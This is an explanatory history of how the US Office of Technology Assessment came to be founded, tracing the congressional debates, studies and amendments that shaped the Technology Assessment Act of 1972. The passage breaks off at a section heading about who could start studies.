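# The Founding of the US Office of Technology Assessment and the Technology Assessment Act of 1972

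## Why did Congress want its own technical advice, and where did "technology assessment" come from?

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was an agency of the US Congress that studied the likely effects of new technologies for congressional committees. President Richard Nixon signed the Technology Assessment Act authorising the office on 13 October 1972. Congress first funded it in November 1973, and it opened in January 1974. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), OTA staff had produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents by the time Congress stopped funding the office in 1995.

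Technology assessment is the study of a technology's direct and indirect effects, good and bad, to inform a policy decision. The term dates from 1966. The complaint that led to OTA is a few years older and at first had little to do with the effects of technology. It was that members of Congress were voting on research programmes they could not judge, and that many of the people who could judge them worked for the president. *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* (Hahn and Chalk, 1972), a guide for members of Congress, begins the law's history with worries about side effects. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) starts earlier, with the shortage of advice, and calls it the most important factor in the founding. Kunkle is mostly right about the order of events, though the two concerns overlapped from the start.

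### Advisers for the president, few for Congress

In 1950 federal support for research and development was $1.1 billion, or 2.5 percent of the federal budget. By the mid-1960s it was about $16 billion, just over 12.5 percent, according to the House Committee on Science and Astronautics' *Federal Policy, Plans and Organization for Science and Technology* (1974). Congress had to approve this money and decide which projects came first.

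The president had help with such choices from a special assistant for science and technology, a President's Science Advisory Committee and, starting in 1962, an Office of Science and Technology to coordinate and evaluate research across the government. The executive agencies under him also had their own scientists and engineers. A legal change in 1962 made the president's science adviser more accessible to Congress, but Kunkle notes that members still felt they needed more and better advice.

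Few members of Congress had any scientific training. Charles Mosher of Ohio, a senior Republican on science matters, said in a 1966 interview that most committees deal with subjects on which everybody has some experience, but his did not. He named one exception, Weston Vivian of Michigan, an engineer with a doctorate, and said that watching Vivian question expert witnesses had been "a revelation."

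George Miller, a California Democrat, chaired the House Committee on Science and Astronautics, whose work had grown sharply after President Kennedy promised in May 1961 to land a man on the moon. At a hearing in 1963, Miller said of the administration's proposals, "We have to take a great deal on faith." He added that members were neither scientists nor rubber stamps for the administration, but they lacked the resources to reach independent judgments. James Fulton, a Pennsylvania Republican, agreed. Congress relied on the Bureau of the Budget, the president's own budget office, and Fulton objected that nobody there compared the scientific merit of different programmes.

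### The Bartlett bill

Senator Edward L. Bartlett, Democrat of Alaska, proposed a remedy on 13 August 1963. According to the Congressional Record (1963), he told the Senate that Congress had appropriated $900 million for research and development fifteen years earlier, $3.4 billion ten years earlier and $14.5 billion in the previous year. He objected that committees too often took their expert advice from the people who had conceived a programme, "the very scientists who will spend the money if the program is authorized". Such witnesses may be the wrong people to ask whether the programme is worth having, even if they are honest.

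Bartlett's bill, S. 2038, would have given each chamber a small Office of Science and Technology. The Speaker would appoint the director of the House office, and the president pro tempore the director of the Senate office. Bartlett modeled the offices on the legislative counsel, the nonpartisan lawyers who serve each chamber, and expected each to have no more than three or four professional staff. The staff would be generalists who knew where to find specialists. They would keep a register of willing consultants and conduct studies on request. They would also send committees reports on important scientific developments, on their own initiative where they saw fit, but committees would be free to ignore any of this help.

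The power to report without being asked was the part of the bill closest to the later idea of early warning, which meant alerting Congress to a technology's effects before they became hard to change. But Bartlett cared mainly about who made the decisions. In December 1963 he told a House subcommittee that "faceless technocrats in long, white coats" were making choices that by law belonged to Congress. His bill went to the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration and never reached the floor.

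Congress already had two support agencies that did some scientific advisory work, so Bartlett overstated when he said it had no source of independent scientific advice. The Legislative Reference Service, a research agency within the Library of Congress, took requests from members and committees. It became the Congressional Research Service (CRS) in 1970. Its director, Lester Jayson, later testified that its staff routinely studied particular technologies and their effects on society. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the congressional audit agency founded in 1921, had also done reviews and analyses that Jayson considered similar.

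Neither agency met this need, though. Mosher later told the House that GAO's auditors looked at programmes after the fact, and Jayson conceded that the Legislative Reference Service had never had to defend a controversial assessment in public. Congress lacked a body with the skill to examine a large programme before the vote and the standing to survive the argument that followed.

### The Daddario subcommittee and its first answer

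In August 1963 Miller's committee set up a Subcommittee on Science, Research, and Development. Congress created several such panels in those years, and most of the others had disappeared by the early 1970s. The chairman was Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who had entered the House in 1959 and had already worked on the space budget. He was a lawyer and former mayor of Middletown. He led the subcommittee until he left the House in January 1971 after an unsuccessful run for governor, and he later became OTA's first director.

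The committee asked the new subcommittee to find out what kind of scientific advice Congress needed and where it could get it. Hearings opened in October 1963 with Frederick Seitz, president of the National Academy of Sciences. Congress had chartered the Academy in 1863 to investigate scientific questions for any government department that asked. Daddario told Seitz that the Academy had been close to the executive branch from the beginning, "and yet this has not been so with the Congress".

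The most telling witness was Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, who told the members that the growth of government science had "exceeded the congressional ability to deal with what the executive is doing". He suggested that they take this up in their inquiry, and Daddario promised to look into it. Wiesner's testimony carries more weight than Miller's or Bartlett's because he spoke for the branch that gained from the imbalance, while members of Congress had an obvious interest in saying that they needed more staff.

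Daddario described the subcommittee's early results in *How Congress Deals with Science and Technology*, a talk he gave at a conference on the peaceful uses of space in the spring of 1964. Before the Second World War, he said, the whole country had spent $300 million a year on research and development. The budget then before Congress included $15.3 billion for government research alone. The subcommittee had reached an agreement with the National Academy of Sciences for help, brought in a panel of experienced research managers, and published two reports. It was preparing a third, on advice for Congress.

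That third report was a staff study, which a library catalogue lists as the House Subcommittee on Science, Research, and Development's *Government and Science, No. 3* (1964). By Kunkle's account, the staff traced the problem to the rising share of the federal budget that went to research, and they soon considered a body of highly trained scientists or technicians who would answer mainly, or only, to Congress. They found no consensus on what sort of advisory system to build, so they did not recommend a new agency. They proposed that Congress make better use of the National Academy of Sciences and the newly founded National Academy of Engineering, add technically trained people to the committee staffs and the Legislative Reference Service, and keep asking committees what they needed.

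Daddario argued more fully for this cautious answer in his speech. Science, he said, is not a single subject like agriculture or transportation. It is part of most national programmes, so it falls to many committees, each of which must weigh the scientific evidence along with everything else in its field. On that view, the expertise belongs in the standing committees, where the decisions are made. The Legislative Reference Service already offered a way to build up the expertise that committees shared, so strengthening it was "only common sense".

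This was a sensible reply to Miller, who had too few people who could read a technical proposal. It did less to answer Bartlett's objection, because an academy with long ties to the executive agencies was not an obvious source of independent judgment on their programmes. Even with better staff, a committee would still look at a technology only when a bill or a budget line raised it, so the study offered very little to a member who worried about consequences that no bill had yet mentioned.

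### The second source: side effects

Daddario was such a member. In the subcommittee's first publication, a 1963 statement of purpose, he had written that Congress faced "many social, political, and economic side effects" of the technological revolution. In *Physics Today* in January 1965, he observed that technology was raising the standard of living but also tended to crowd people together in ways that left them less free than their forebears. Hahn and Chalk report that the committee began serious work on the subject that year.

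The result was the subcommittee's progress report of 17 October 1966, which Hahn and Chalk identify as the first to use the term "technology assessment". Its examples included environmental problems such as pollution, toxic pesticides, radioactive waste and the exhaustion of resources, but also jobs lost to machines and invasions of personal liberty through electronic snooping and computer data banks.

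In the past, the subcommittee wrote, innovations had come slowly and people had used them on a modest scale, which left time to adjust to the side effects or to change course if the threat grew large. But scientific knowledge was now doubling every decade or so, it argued, and people had to foresee and prevent a new technology's faults because they could no longer count on working them out during "a leisurely shakedown cruise", the trial voyage on which a crew finds the defects in a new ship. The subcommittee therefore concluded that Congress would benefit from an "early warning" system for good results as well as bad ones.

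Early warning is worthwhile only where harm comes quickly or cannot be undone. Otherwise, an auditor who looks back, as GAO did, may be enough. The subcommittee asserted the acceleration more than it demonstrated it, although pesticides and radioactive waste were fair examples of effects that outlast the decision that caused them.

The subcommittee also changed the kind of expert Congress would need. Its members thought technology alone would solve few of the problems ahead, so the government had to combine the social sciences with the physical sciences and engineering and treat each problem as a whole system. Bartlett's three or four scientific generalists could hardly have done work that broad.

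### H.R. 6698 and Daddario's definition

On 7 March 1967 Daddario introduced H.R. 6698, a bill to create a Technology Assessment Board. He meant it mainly to start a discussion, and it did not pass. The board would have supplied technical information to the executive branch as well as to Congress, whereas Miller and Bartlett had wanted Congress to have its own adviser.

That summer Daddario sent Miller a formal statement defining the new activity. Hahn and Chalk reproduce the definition at length, and its clauses are worth reading separately because several are in tension with one another.

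- Technology assessment is "a form of policy research" that gives policymakers a balanced appraisal. The customer is the person who has to decide. The product is an appraisal, and the decision stays with the customer.
- At its best it would "ask the right questions" and get accurate answers in time to be of use. Choosing the questions is therefore part of the work. An office that only answered what committees asked would be doing half of it.
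- It identifies policy issues, assesses the effects of alternative courses of action, and presents findings. A study of one technology in isolation would fall short, since the policymaker needs to know what the other options would do. Daddario did not mention recommendations.
- It appraises the "nature, significance, status, and merit of a technological program". The first three are matters of description. Merit is a judgment, and a finding that a programme has little merit is hard to tell from advice to drop it.
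- It should uncover three types of consequences: desirable, undesirable and uncertain. The first of these separates assessment from a search for hazards. The last obliges the assessor to report what nobody yet knows.
- The assessor has to establish cause and effect from the source of an action to the place where its consequences fall. With a pesticide, that would mean following the chemical from the field to the river and the fish, and showing at each step that it caused the harm.
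- The work covers short-term and long-range effects, but concentrates on those that people can predict "with a useful degree of probability".

The last clause is the hardest to reconcile with early warning. The earlier a technology is assessed, the more freedom Congress has to change its course, but the harder it is to predict anything about it. Daddario did not set a threshold for a useful degree of probability or explain how an office should divide its effort between the consequences it could forecast and the uncertain ones it was also supposed to uncover.

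In the same statement he warned that too much assessment could stifle technological advance, and that there were risks in both acting and not acting. But he added that technologists tended to overlook the hazards of their own exciting inventions, and that many major effects were irreversible and so took choices away from people in the future. Returning to the complaint of 1963, he wrote that the technical information policymakers needed was often missing or in the wrong form. Even good technical information was not enough, he wrote, because they also had to consider the social, economic and legal results of their actions.

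Kunkle describes Daddario as more drawn to the technical fix, the use of new technology to solve the problems of the old, than to slowing development down. In his 1964 speech, Daddario praised research as a source of jobs in New England, citing a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston finding that six research-heavy industries accounted for 85 percent of the employment gains in the region's expanding industries over five years. When he introduced a later version of his bill in April 1970, after the national academies had studied the idea for him, he told the House that nearly every major ill had some technological cause, and that every one of them also had at least part of its cure in "better managed and better used technology".

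## How did Daddario's subcommittee turn the idea into a bill?

Daddario introduced H.R. 6698 in 1967 to start a discussion. His subcommittee then spent three years working out what an assessment office should do and who should run it. Hahn and Chalk describe a three-part programme: hearings and seminars to refine the idea, studies by the two national academies that would include trial assessments, and a study by the Legislative Reference Service.

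The subcommittee began with a two-day seminar in September 1967, at which its members talked with academics and popular science writers. The Congressional Research Service's *Public Participation and Technology Assessment*, a survey of the law's history, finds that most speakers thought the public's role was to learn the results. Harvey Brooks, dean of engineering at Harvard, wrote to Daddario afterwards that the evidence behind a decision should be open to review and cross-examination. But he thought complete openness at every stage would "completely destroy the integrity of the process", because it would expose every tentative idea that later proved wrong.

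### The studies

The Legislative Reference Service finished first, in April 1969. *Technical information for Congress* (1969) reviewed 14 cases in which Congress had already done some kind of technology assessment while gathering technical information. The cases gave the subcommittee a record of how committees managed without a specialist office, but could not show whether such an office would have done better.

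The National Academy of Engineering's *Study of technology assessment* (1969) followed in July. Its committee on public policy ran three trial assessments and used them to develop techniques for later assessments. The engineers advised choosing team members for their expertise, not as representatives of interested parties. They also advised that people affected by a technology should present their views to the team, and that the team should make a special effort to hear from those who had no organisation to speak for them. They reported that teams with a wide range of personal interests had focused on the public interest and "neutralize[d] the biases" of the organisations their members came from.

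They also considered where an assessment should begin. Kellman (1974) explains in *Assessing Technology for Policy Makers* that an assessor can start from a problem, which works well when a technology is doing direct harm but tends to identify only its bad effects in the present and near future. The assessor can also start from the technology and follow all its consequences, which is broader but gets harder the further the consequences extend.

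The trials showed that a team of experts could complete an assessment and agree on it. This is fairly weak evidence of feasibility, because the experts judged their own neutrality and there had been little time to check their forecasts. At the end of 1972, Hahn and Chalk thought enough was known to open an office, but they counted only a few successful assessments of the kind Congress would need and warned that it "would be dangerous to expect too much too soon".

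The National Academy of Sciences' *Technology: Processes of Assessment and Choice* also appeared in July 1969. Brooks chaired the 17-member panel that wrote it, and Laurence Tribe of Harvard was the panel's executive director. The panel had planned to study past failures to foresee the effects of new technologies and ask how to do better. It dropped this plan because it judged technologies and their effects too varied for any manageable number of cases to represent. If that is right, it also limits what anyone could conclude from the engineers' three trials or the Service's 14 cases. The panel turned instead to designing an organisation.

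The panel's main complaint was that the agencies that judged technologies were often the same ones that promoted them or protected the public from them. In the chapter *Approaches and Recommendations*, the panel therefore asked for a body with the power "to study and to recommend but not to act". This body should not run technical programmes, enforce regulations, or approve or block anyone else's projects. The panel reasoned that choosing between technologies meant choosing between the interests of different people, which in a representative government was a job for elected politicians and the regulators they had specifically authorised.

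But the panel also wanted the new body to have influence, so it proposed to put one part close to the president and another close to Congress. On the president's side, an enlarged Office of Science and Technology would set priorities, publish an annual report and write policy papers. A new division of the National Science Foundation, the government's main agency for funding basic research, would pay outsiders to do most of the studies. The panel thought the total budget might eventually reach about $50 million, with some 80 percent going to contracts and grants. It considered the grants essential to early warning, because independent researchers would propose studies of problems that politicians had not yet noticed.

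For Congress the panel offered two designs and declined to choose between them:

| | Joint committee | Office serving all of Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Who would run it | Members of both chambers, perhaps with a rotating chairman | A director named by the president with the Senate's consent, removable only by both chambers |
| Staff | Small and highly qualified | About 15 professionals |
| Who would set its work | The committee itself | The vice president, the Speaker or the chairman of any interested committee |
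| Attraction | Political visibility, and readiness to question the assumptions behind a decision | Usefulness to the many committees that deal with technology |
| Danger | Politics could corrupt its judgment | It could be "politically colorless to the point of ineffectuality" |

The members also disagreed about whether the president's part or the part in Congress should carry more weight. They agreed that the existing congressional committees were too specialised and too jealous of one another to do the job, and that an independent commission would be too far from power.

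Hahn and Chalk list only these three studies, but Kellman counts a fourth, the National Academy of Public Administration's *Technology assessment system for Executive Branch* (July 1970). Some accounts leave it out, perhaps because it covered the executive branch and came out after the subcommittee had finished its hearings on a bill for Congress.

### The 1969 hearings

The subcommittee took testimony on seven days between 18 November and 12 December 1969. The printed record, the House Committee on Science and Astronautics' *Technology Assessment* (1969), covers the needs of both the legislative and executive branches, according to its catalogue entry. Representative George Brown of California opened by saying that it was time for Congress to have its own assessment organisation. The Library of Congress and the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, offered to help.

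John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories agreed with the engineers that experts should do the assessing. Harold Green, a law professor at George Washington University, disagreed in a paper printed with the hearings. He argued that the real issue was how much risk the public would accept for which benefits, and that experts had no special authority to settle it. He wanted someone to present the risks to Congress vigorously and in ordinary language, so that the public and its representatives could decide.

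Louis Mayo, a colleague of Green's who had also sat on the National Academy of Sciences panel, suggested informal public hearings. Formal hearings favoured groups that were already organised, and some people would not realise that a technology was going to affect them. Vary Coates, who worked in Mayo's programme, had compared several earlier federal assessments and found that only one, by a commission on product safety, invited the public to take part. The commission's interim report on toys led to new legislation.

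Pierce and Green were partly talking about different tasks. Expertise is needed to trace what a pesticide does to a river, but not to decide whether the crop is worth the harm to the fish. Daddario's definition had combined the two by asking for both an account of consequences and a judgment of merit.

### H.R. 17046 and the question of a separate office

Daddario introduced H.R. 17046 in April 1970. It proposed an Office of Technology Assessment with a board to make policy and a director to carry it out. The 1967 bill had provided for a board of five, all named by the president. The new board would have thirteen members:

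- two senators, from different parties
- two representatives, from different parties
- the Comptroller General
- the director of the Legislative Reference Service, soon to become CRS
- seven members of the public, named by the president with the Senate's consent

The public members had to be eminent in science or engineering, experienced in running technological activities, or qualified by their contributions to education or public affairs. "Public" therefore meant people outside government more than ordinary citizens. The board had plenty of expertise, but the president chose seven of the thirteen people in charge of the office, even though it was meant to free Congress from relying on the president's experts.

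The subcommittee heard witnesses on the bill in Washington on six days in May and June, and Hahn and Chalk also mention hearings in California and Missouri that spring. Elmer Staats, the Comptroller General, wanted the director to have a vote on the board. He also thought a public member should be chairman, because the government members were busy and an outsider would make a better impression. Edward Wenk, a professor of engineering and public affairs at the University of Washington, preferred the 1967 bill's twelve-member advisory council, which included labour, industry and the general public.

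Two Republicans on the subcommittee's parent committee worried about the cost. Larry Winn of Kansas supported the idea but hoped to carry it out and still save $5 million. James Fulton asked what Congress would save if the Legislative Reference Service took on the work, and Jayson, the Service's director, gave him some encouragement. By Kunkle's account, he testified that the Service or GAO, or both together, could reasonably house the new function. He said that "two agencies require more support than one", since each would need its own building, administration and senior staff. The Service would have to grow, particularly to manage contracts, but it already had a team of specialists to build on.

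Jayson then gave arguments against his own proposal, partly by quoting Wenk. The Service lacked practice in defending controversial studies against interests that might try to suppress them, and it had never criticised executive agencies before a congressional committee or recommended priorities to one. An agency that took on such studies would need respect, lasting public support and protection from powerful factions, and Jayson admitted that no government agency had all three. He still thought the Service could earn credibility if it chose its first tasks carefully and hired highly respected people.

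Jayson's concessions deserve some weight because he had an obvious interest in a larger Service. They do not settle the matter in favour of a separate office, since a new office would also start with no record of surviving controversy. However, it could have senior members of Congress on its board from the start to defend its work.

### Could anyone foresee the effects?

Larry Ruff, an economist at the University of California at San Diego, attacked the idea at the subcommittee's 1970 hearings on technology assessment and the environment. He doubted that assessment was useful, harmless or even possible. Human societies were so complex and interconnected, he said, that no person or committee could work out the direct and indirect effects of a technology "even in the past". He argued that the environment lacked a market, and that Congress could supply one "by making each polluter pay a fee".

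A fee is attractive because it requires much less foresight. A firm that pays for every unit of waste it releases has a reason to cut that waste as cheaply as it can, and nobody in Washington has to predict which technology it will choose. But setting the fee requires finding out which wastes do harm and roughly how much, which is already part of an assessment. A pollution fee also doesn't address the subcommittee's other worries, such as electronic snooping.

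The management writer Peter Drucker similarly predicted that the agency was guaranteed "to be a fiasco". The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress* quotes this forecast and lists Drucker among critics who held that nobody can know the long-term effects of a new technology.

Supporters responded by making more modest claims for assessment. An article in Resources, written soon after the Act passed, conceded that a full assessment was "obviously impossible" but pointed out that industry made partial ones all the time. Drug companies, for example, rejected large numbers of substances for each one they adopted. Hahn and Chalk added that Congress makes every decision with incomplete information, and that an assessor's job is to provide as much as is available. This is a good reply to anyone who demands certainty, but a weaker one to Ruff, because a company can test a drug for side effects before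 selling it, while nobody can run that kind of trial on a society.

### "Technology arrestment"

Critics in industry suspected that a body set up to study innovations would end up stopping them, and called the idea "technology arrestment" or "technology harassment". Kunkle shows how strong the language became by quoting Leon Green of Lockheed and William O. Baker of Bell Laboratories, including the claim that assessment could subvert principles "at the very heart of democracy". The quotations come from a book published in 1973, so they are better evidence of the general mood than of what the subcommittee heard in 1970. According to The New Atlantis, some scientists had a related fear that Congress would use the office to micromanage research.

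Brooks's panel had taken this worry seriously. It warned that assessors would tend to exaggerate risks, because people find it easier to foresee a difficulty than the invention that will overcome it. An established industry could also use a published list of bad effects to try to keep out a competitor. Denying the new body any power to block projects was meant to help, but the panel expected the body to be influential anyway and accepted that its mere existence could worry innovators. Most members thought it would change the kind of innovation without reducing the amount. Morris Tanenbaum of Western Electric did not fully agree and wrote a separate statement.

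### Daddario's answer, and a narrower proposal

Daddario replied with some heat that Ruff was treating assessment as another form of regulation, which was "exactly what we do not intend to do". He said the committee did not mean to "regulate every gadget that comes down". It wanted to examine the complicated technical side of the programmes Congress paid for and find out how they could work better.

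This answered industry better than it answered Ruff, who had said that assessment was impossible and whose own remedy, a fee on pollution, was a form of government control. It did help indirectly against his objection, because a forecast too doubtful to justify a ban may still be useful to a committee.

The reply also narrowed the proposal to a way of improving congressional programmes. In April, Daddario had told the House that assessment would evaluate the impact on society of "existing, new and developing technologies", and had called the environment the most glaring example of the need for it. In late May he put more stress on independence from the executive branch, saying that Congress could "assure its role as an equal branch in our Federal structure" only if it had its own sources of technical information. James Symington, a Missouri Democrat on the committee, said that Congress had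 tended simply to go along with the administration's initiatives. This repeated the complaint of 1963, which was easier to defend than a plan to watch over technology.

On 15 July 1970 the sponsors replaced H.R. 17046 with H.R. 18469. The new bill kept the board at thirteen members but cut the public members, whom the president appointed, from seven to six, so they no longer made up a majority. It also made the director a member of the board, with a vote on everything except his own appointment or removal, and gave specific duties to GAO, CRS and the National Science Foundation.

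The Committee on Science and Astronautics approved the bill unanimously in September. Under the bill, Congress would still get "early warning" of the probable effects of technology, good and bad. But the committee's report described the office's work as "informational functions" and ruled out both control and recommendation. Brooks's panel had ruled out control too, but it had expected its assessors to write papers recommending specific actions to Congress and the president.

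Daddario no longer proposed that the office tell Congress what to do, but H.R. 18469 did not reduce the office's powers. The board or the director could start an assessment without a committee's request, so the office could raise subjects that Congress had not asked about. It could also hold hearings and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents.

The bill never came to a vote. It did not have the approval of the House Rules Committee, which controls what reaches the floor, and Kunkle notes that no version got that approval until 1972. On 16 September 1970, supporters tried to add the text to a measure already before the House. A member objected that it was not germane, meaning that it did not deal with the same subject, and the presiding officer agreed. The House did no more on the bill that year. Senator Gordon Allott, a Colorado Republican, had introduced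 a companion bill in July, but the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration, where Bartlett's bill had died seven years earlier, took no action on it.

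## How did the bill pass, and what did the Act set up?

Daddario left the House in January 1971, and John Davis, a Georgia Democrat, took over his subcommittee and his bill. On 2 February Davis and 24 other members reintroduced the 1970 text as H.R. 3269. The subcommittee approved it unchanged in June. The full Committee on Science and Astronautics then made several amendments, which Hahn and Chalk call minor, and reported the result on 16 August as H.R. 10243. One amendment cut the number of public members on the board, to be appointed by the president, from six to four, leaving eleven members in total.

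The proposal also had a better start in the Senate this time. Senator B. Everett Jordan chaired the Committee on Rules and Administration, where Bartlett's and Allott's bills had died. He and four other senators introduced S. 2302, which was identical to H.R. 10243.

By then Congress had fought the Nixon administration over two expensive technologies, the supersonic transport (an airliner designed to fly faster than sound) and the anti-ballistic missile (a weapon for shooting down incoming nuclear missiles). According to Kunkle, the administration supported both, but some of the president's own science advisers opposed them before Congress, and people came to suspect that the expert advice on both was tainted. Members had complained in 1963 that they had too little advice, and now they also had reason to doubt the advice they got.

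Nixon regarded the advisers' testimony as insubordination and abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee in January 1973, too late to affect any vote on the bill. Kunkle treats the two disputes as background and does not trace any member's vote to them, so it is hard to tell how much they helped the bill.

### The House debate

The House Rules Committee held a hearing on 1 February 1972, and the House debated the bill a week later. Delbert Latta, an Ohio Republican on the Rules Committee, asked about the office's power. The science committee's report had described the board as a "policymaking body", and Latta thought the term was poorly chosen, since the office would work for Congress and make rules only for itself.

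Davis agreed at once. He said the office would have no policymaking power over Congress and would not take over oversight, investigation or any other congressional function. Marvin Esch, a Michigan Republican on the subcommittee, added that it was not even meant to recommend a course of action.

Mosher, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that Congress was too often "flying blind" when it made decisions about new technology, and was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". Another supporter warned that without this kind of help Congress would gradually lose its constitutional authority.

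Other Republicans objected to the cost. H. R. Gross of Iowa, known for his frugality, called the proposal "one more boondoggling board" and asked why GAO could not hire the few people needed. John Rousselot of California complained about the growth of the Washington bureaucracy and suggested adding staff to the House's existing space committee. Supporters replied that assessments would save money. They said committees could begin hearings better informed, and Congress could learn of harmful effects before it paid for a technology.

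Davis told Rousselot that technology caused problems for almost every committee, including those on agriculture and commerce, so giving the work to one of them would start fights over jurisdiction. Daddario had used the same fact in 1964 to argue for placing experts in each committee, while Davis used it to argue for an office they could all share. Davis's conclusion is at least as reasonable, since few committees could afford a full team of their own.

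Mosher responded to suggestions that GAO or CRS could do the work. He said that GAO examined programmes after the event, while the purpose of the bill was to anticipate. He said that CRS had great competence, but not of the right type, and that it lacked the necessary "interests and attitudes". He added that the Library of Congress took requests from individual members, whereas OTA would take them only from committees because its studies would be much larger.

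The last point is the strongest, because a service that has to answer every member's questions will struggle to free people for a long study. The point about GAO is weaker, because Mosher described what its auditors did at the time, while Gross was asking what they could do with a new task and new staff. Jayson had testified in 1970 that either agency could reasonably take on the work.

The promises to Latta also made Gross harder to answer, because an office that would only supply information looked more like the agencies Congress already had.

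### The Brooks amendment

The last amendment before the final vote changed the bill more than any other. It came from Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat who chaired the Joint Committee on Congressional Operations (not Harvey Brooks, who led the National Academy of Sciences panel). He was willing to pay for experts, but only if Congress chose them. He said the bill "provides for the executive branch to run and control this office".

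Brooks based his argument on who would fill the eleven seats. Four belonged to members of Congress. The president would appoint the four public members, and he also appointed the Comptroller General. The Librarian of Congress, another presidential appointee, chose the director of CRS. Those six could outvote the four members of Congress and pick OTA's director, who would take the eleventh seat and give the president, by Brooks's count, a majority of "7 to 4".

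Brooks's count is correct only if the heads of GAO and CRS would side with the president, although both ran agencies that worked for Congress. If they had sided with Congress, the president's four public members would have lost six to four when the board chose a director. The committee had also been reducing the president's share of the board since 1970. Even so, Brooks had found a weakness, because the sponsors had presented the office as independent of the executive branch while letting the president choose as many board members as Congress did.

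Brooks proposed a board of ten members of Congress, with three majority-party members and two minority-party members from each chamber. Democrats controlled both chambers, so they would have had six seats. The board would choose the director.

The amendment also took away several powers:

- The director could no longer start an assessment. Only the board or a committee chairman could.
- The director and the office could no longer call hearings or report findings on their own authority.
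- The office lost its power to issue subpoenas.

The House adopted the amendment by 29 votes to 19. It also accepted a proposal from Representative Henderson to remove the director's freedom to hire and pay professional staff outside the usual federal rules. Davis did not object to this second change.

The science committee had wanted public members on the board because few members of Congress were scientists, but the amended bill gave Brooks's board no outside experts and no formal way to consult any.

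### What carried the bill?

The House then passed the amended bill by 256 votes to 118. Democrats voted 180 to 39 for the bill, while Republicans voted 79 to 76 against it.

Kunkle concludes from Brooks's argument that the bill would have failed if its sponsors had not stressed that it would help Congress against the executive branch. He thinks this desire for independence mattered more to the founding of OTA than concern about the environment. Much of the debate supports him. Mosher and Davis both emphasised the imbalance between the branches, and Brooks would accept the office only as a way to correct it. Aviation Week (1972), a trade magazine, reported on 14 February that the new office would give Congress "independent means of assessing validity of technological claims".

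The votes are less conclusive. The party split fits Kunkle's explanation, because Democrats had more reason to want their own experts with a Republican in the White House. But it also fits an ordinary disagreement about spending, and Gross and Rousselot, who complained about the cost, were both Republicans. Only 48 members voted on the Brooks amendment, while 374 voted on passage. The House never voted on the bill without the amendment, so nobody knows whether that version would have failed.

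The environment may also have come up less because it was less controversial. Hahn and Chalk list several measures from 1969 to 1971, beginning with the National Environmental Policy Act, as signs that Congress had already accepted the idea of studying the effects of federal activities. Members usually argue about what is in dispute, which in February 1972 was who would control the office and what it would cost. The debate is therefore good evidence of why the office took its form, but weaker evidence of why 256 members wanted one.

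### What the Senate changed

A subcommittee of Jordan's committee held a hearing on 2 March. Davis did not try to have the Brooks amendment removed there, but he said that if the senators kept a board made up only of members of Congress, it should have equal numbers from each chamber and each party. He wanted the director restored to the board, at least as a nonvoting member, and again able to start assessments. He also suggested an advisory council made up of eight members of the public, the Comptroller General and the director of CRS.

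Mosher wanted equal numbers from each party because he did not want the board to work like a joint committee. Brooks disagreed, saying the party with the responsibility should have the authority, and he still insisted that no staff member should be able to start anything. Senator Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, approved of congressional control of the board but thought a director of high standing should be able to start some studies. Daddario, who had left Congress by then, asked the senators to let the public take part early, "through an advisory mechanism perhaps".

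The committee unanimously approved a new version on 13 September. Brooks kept his main point, that every voting member of the board would be a member of Congress. Davis got equal numbers of board members from each party, a non-voting seat for the director, power for the director to start assessments in consultation with the board, and an Advisory Council with ten public members instead of eight. The new version gave the board the power to issue subpoenas by majority vote.

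| Version | Members of Congress | Public members chosen by the president | Other members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 17046, April 1970 | 4 | 7 | Comptroller General; director of the Legislative Reference Service | 13 |
| H.R. 10243 as reported, August 1971 | 4 | 4 | Comptroller General; director of CRS; director of OTA | 11 |
| H.R. 10243 as passed by the House, February 1972 | 10 (6 majority, 4 minority) | None | None | 10 |
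| Final Act, October 1972 | 12 (6 majority, 6 minority) | None | Director of OTA, without a vote | 13 |

Kunkle writes that the conference between the two chambers gave the parties equal numbers on the board and added the Advisory Council. But the bill texts and committee report in *Public Participation and Technology Assessment* show that the version the Senate passed already included both. The committee described the Council as a way to make up for the public members whom the House had removed from the board.

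The Senate passed the bill on 14 September without debate or a roll call, so there is little record of senators' reasons. Negotiators from the two chambers met on 21 September and accepted the Senate version with minor and technical changes. The Senate approved the conference report on 22 September, according to the legislative history printed with the Act, which cites the Congressional Record. Hahn and Chalk give both that date and 25 September. The conference report reached the House on 25 September, and the House agreed to it on 4 October without objection. Nixon signed the Act on 13 October. Miller observed that this was only the third time Congress had created an independent body within the legislative branch to serve its own needs.

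### The office's purpose and functions

The Act opens with findings that include both of the complaints behind the office. The first is that technology has increasingly large and widespread effects, good and bad, on "the natural and social environment", and that policymakers should anticipate them as fully as possible. The second is that Congress lacks "adequate and timely information, independently developed" about those effects. Listing the effects first is weak evidence against Kunkle, because the bill's sponsors drafted the findings, which are better evidence of what the sponsors believed than of what persuaded the House.

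The wording of the office's basic task changed during 1972. In the version the House passed, quoted that May in Physics Today's *Senate to vote on Office of Technology Assessment*, the office was to provide "an early warning" of probable impacts and help Congress decide the relative priorities of programmes. The final Act asks for "early indications" of beneficial and adverse impacts and does not mention priorities. The office could still look ahead, but the new wording seems to give it less scope to tell Congress which problems to focus on.

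The Act then lists eight functions:

1. Identify the existing or probable impacts of technologies and technological programmes.
2. Establish cause and effect where possible.
3. Identify other technological methods of carrying out a programme.
4. Identify other programmes that could achieve the same goal.
5. Estimate and compare the impacts of these alternatives.
6. Present completed findings to the appropriate legislative authorities.
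7. Identify where the office needs more research or data to support its estimates.
8. Carry out related work when those entitled to start an assessment direct it.

The third and fourth are easy to confuse. If Congress were considering a new nuclear power station, a different type of reactor would be another method, while helping people use less electricity would be another programme.

Most of the list follows Daddario's 1967 definition, with two differences. He had said that an assessor must establish cause and effect, but the Act requires this only "where possible", a sensible concession to critics such as Ruff. Daddario had also asked for an appraisal of a programme's merit, but the Act requires only comparisons of impacts and leaves the judgment of merit to Congress.

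### Who could start a study, and who could read it

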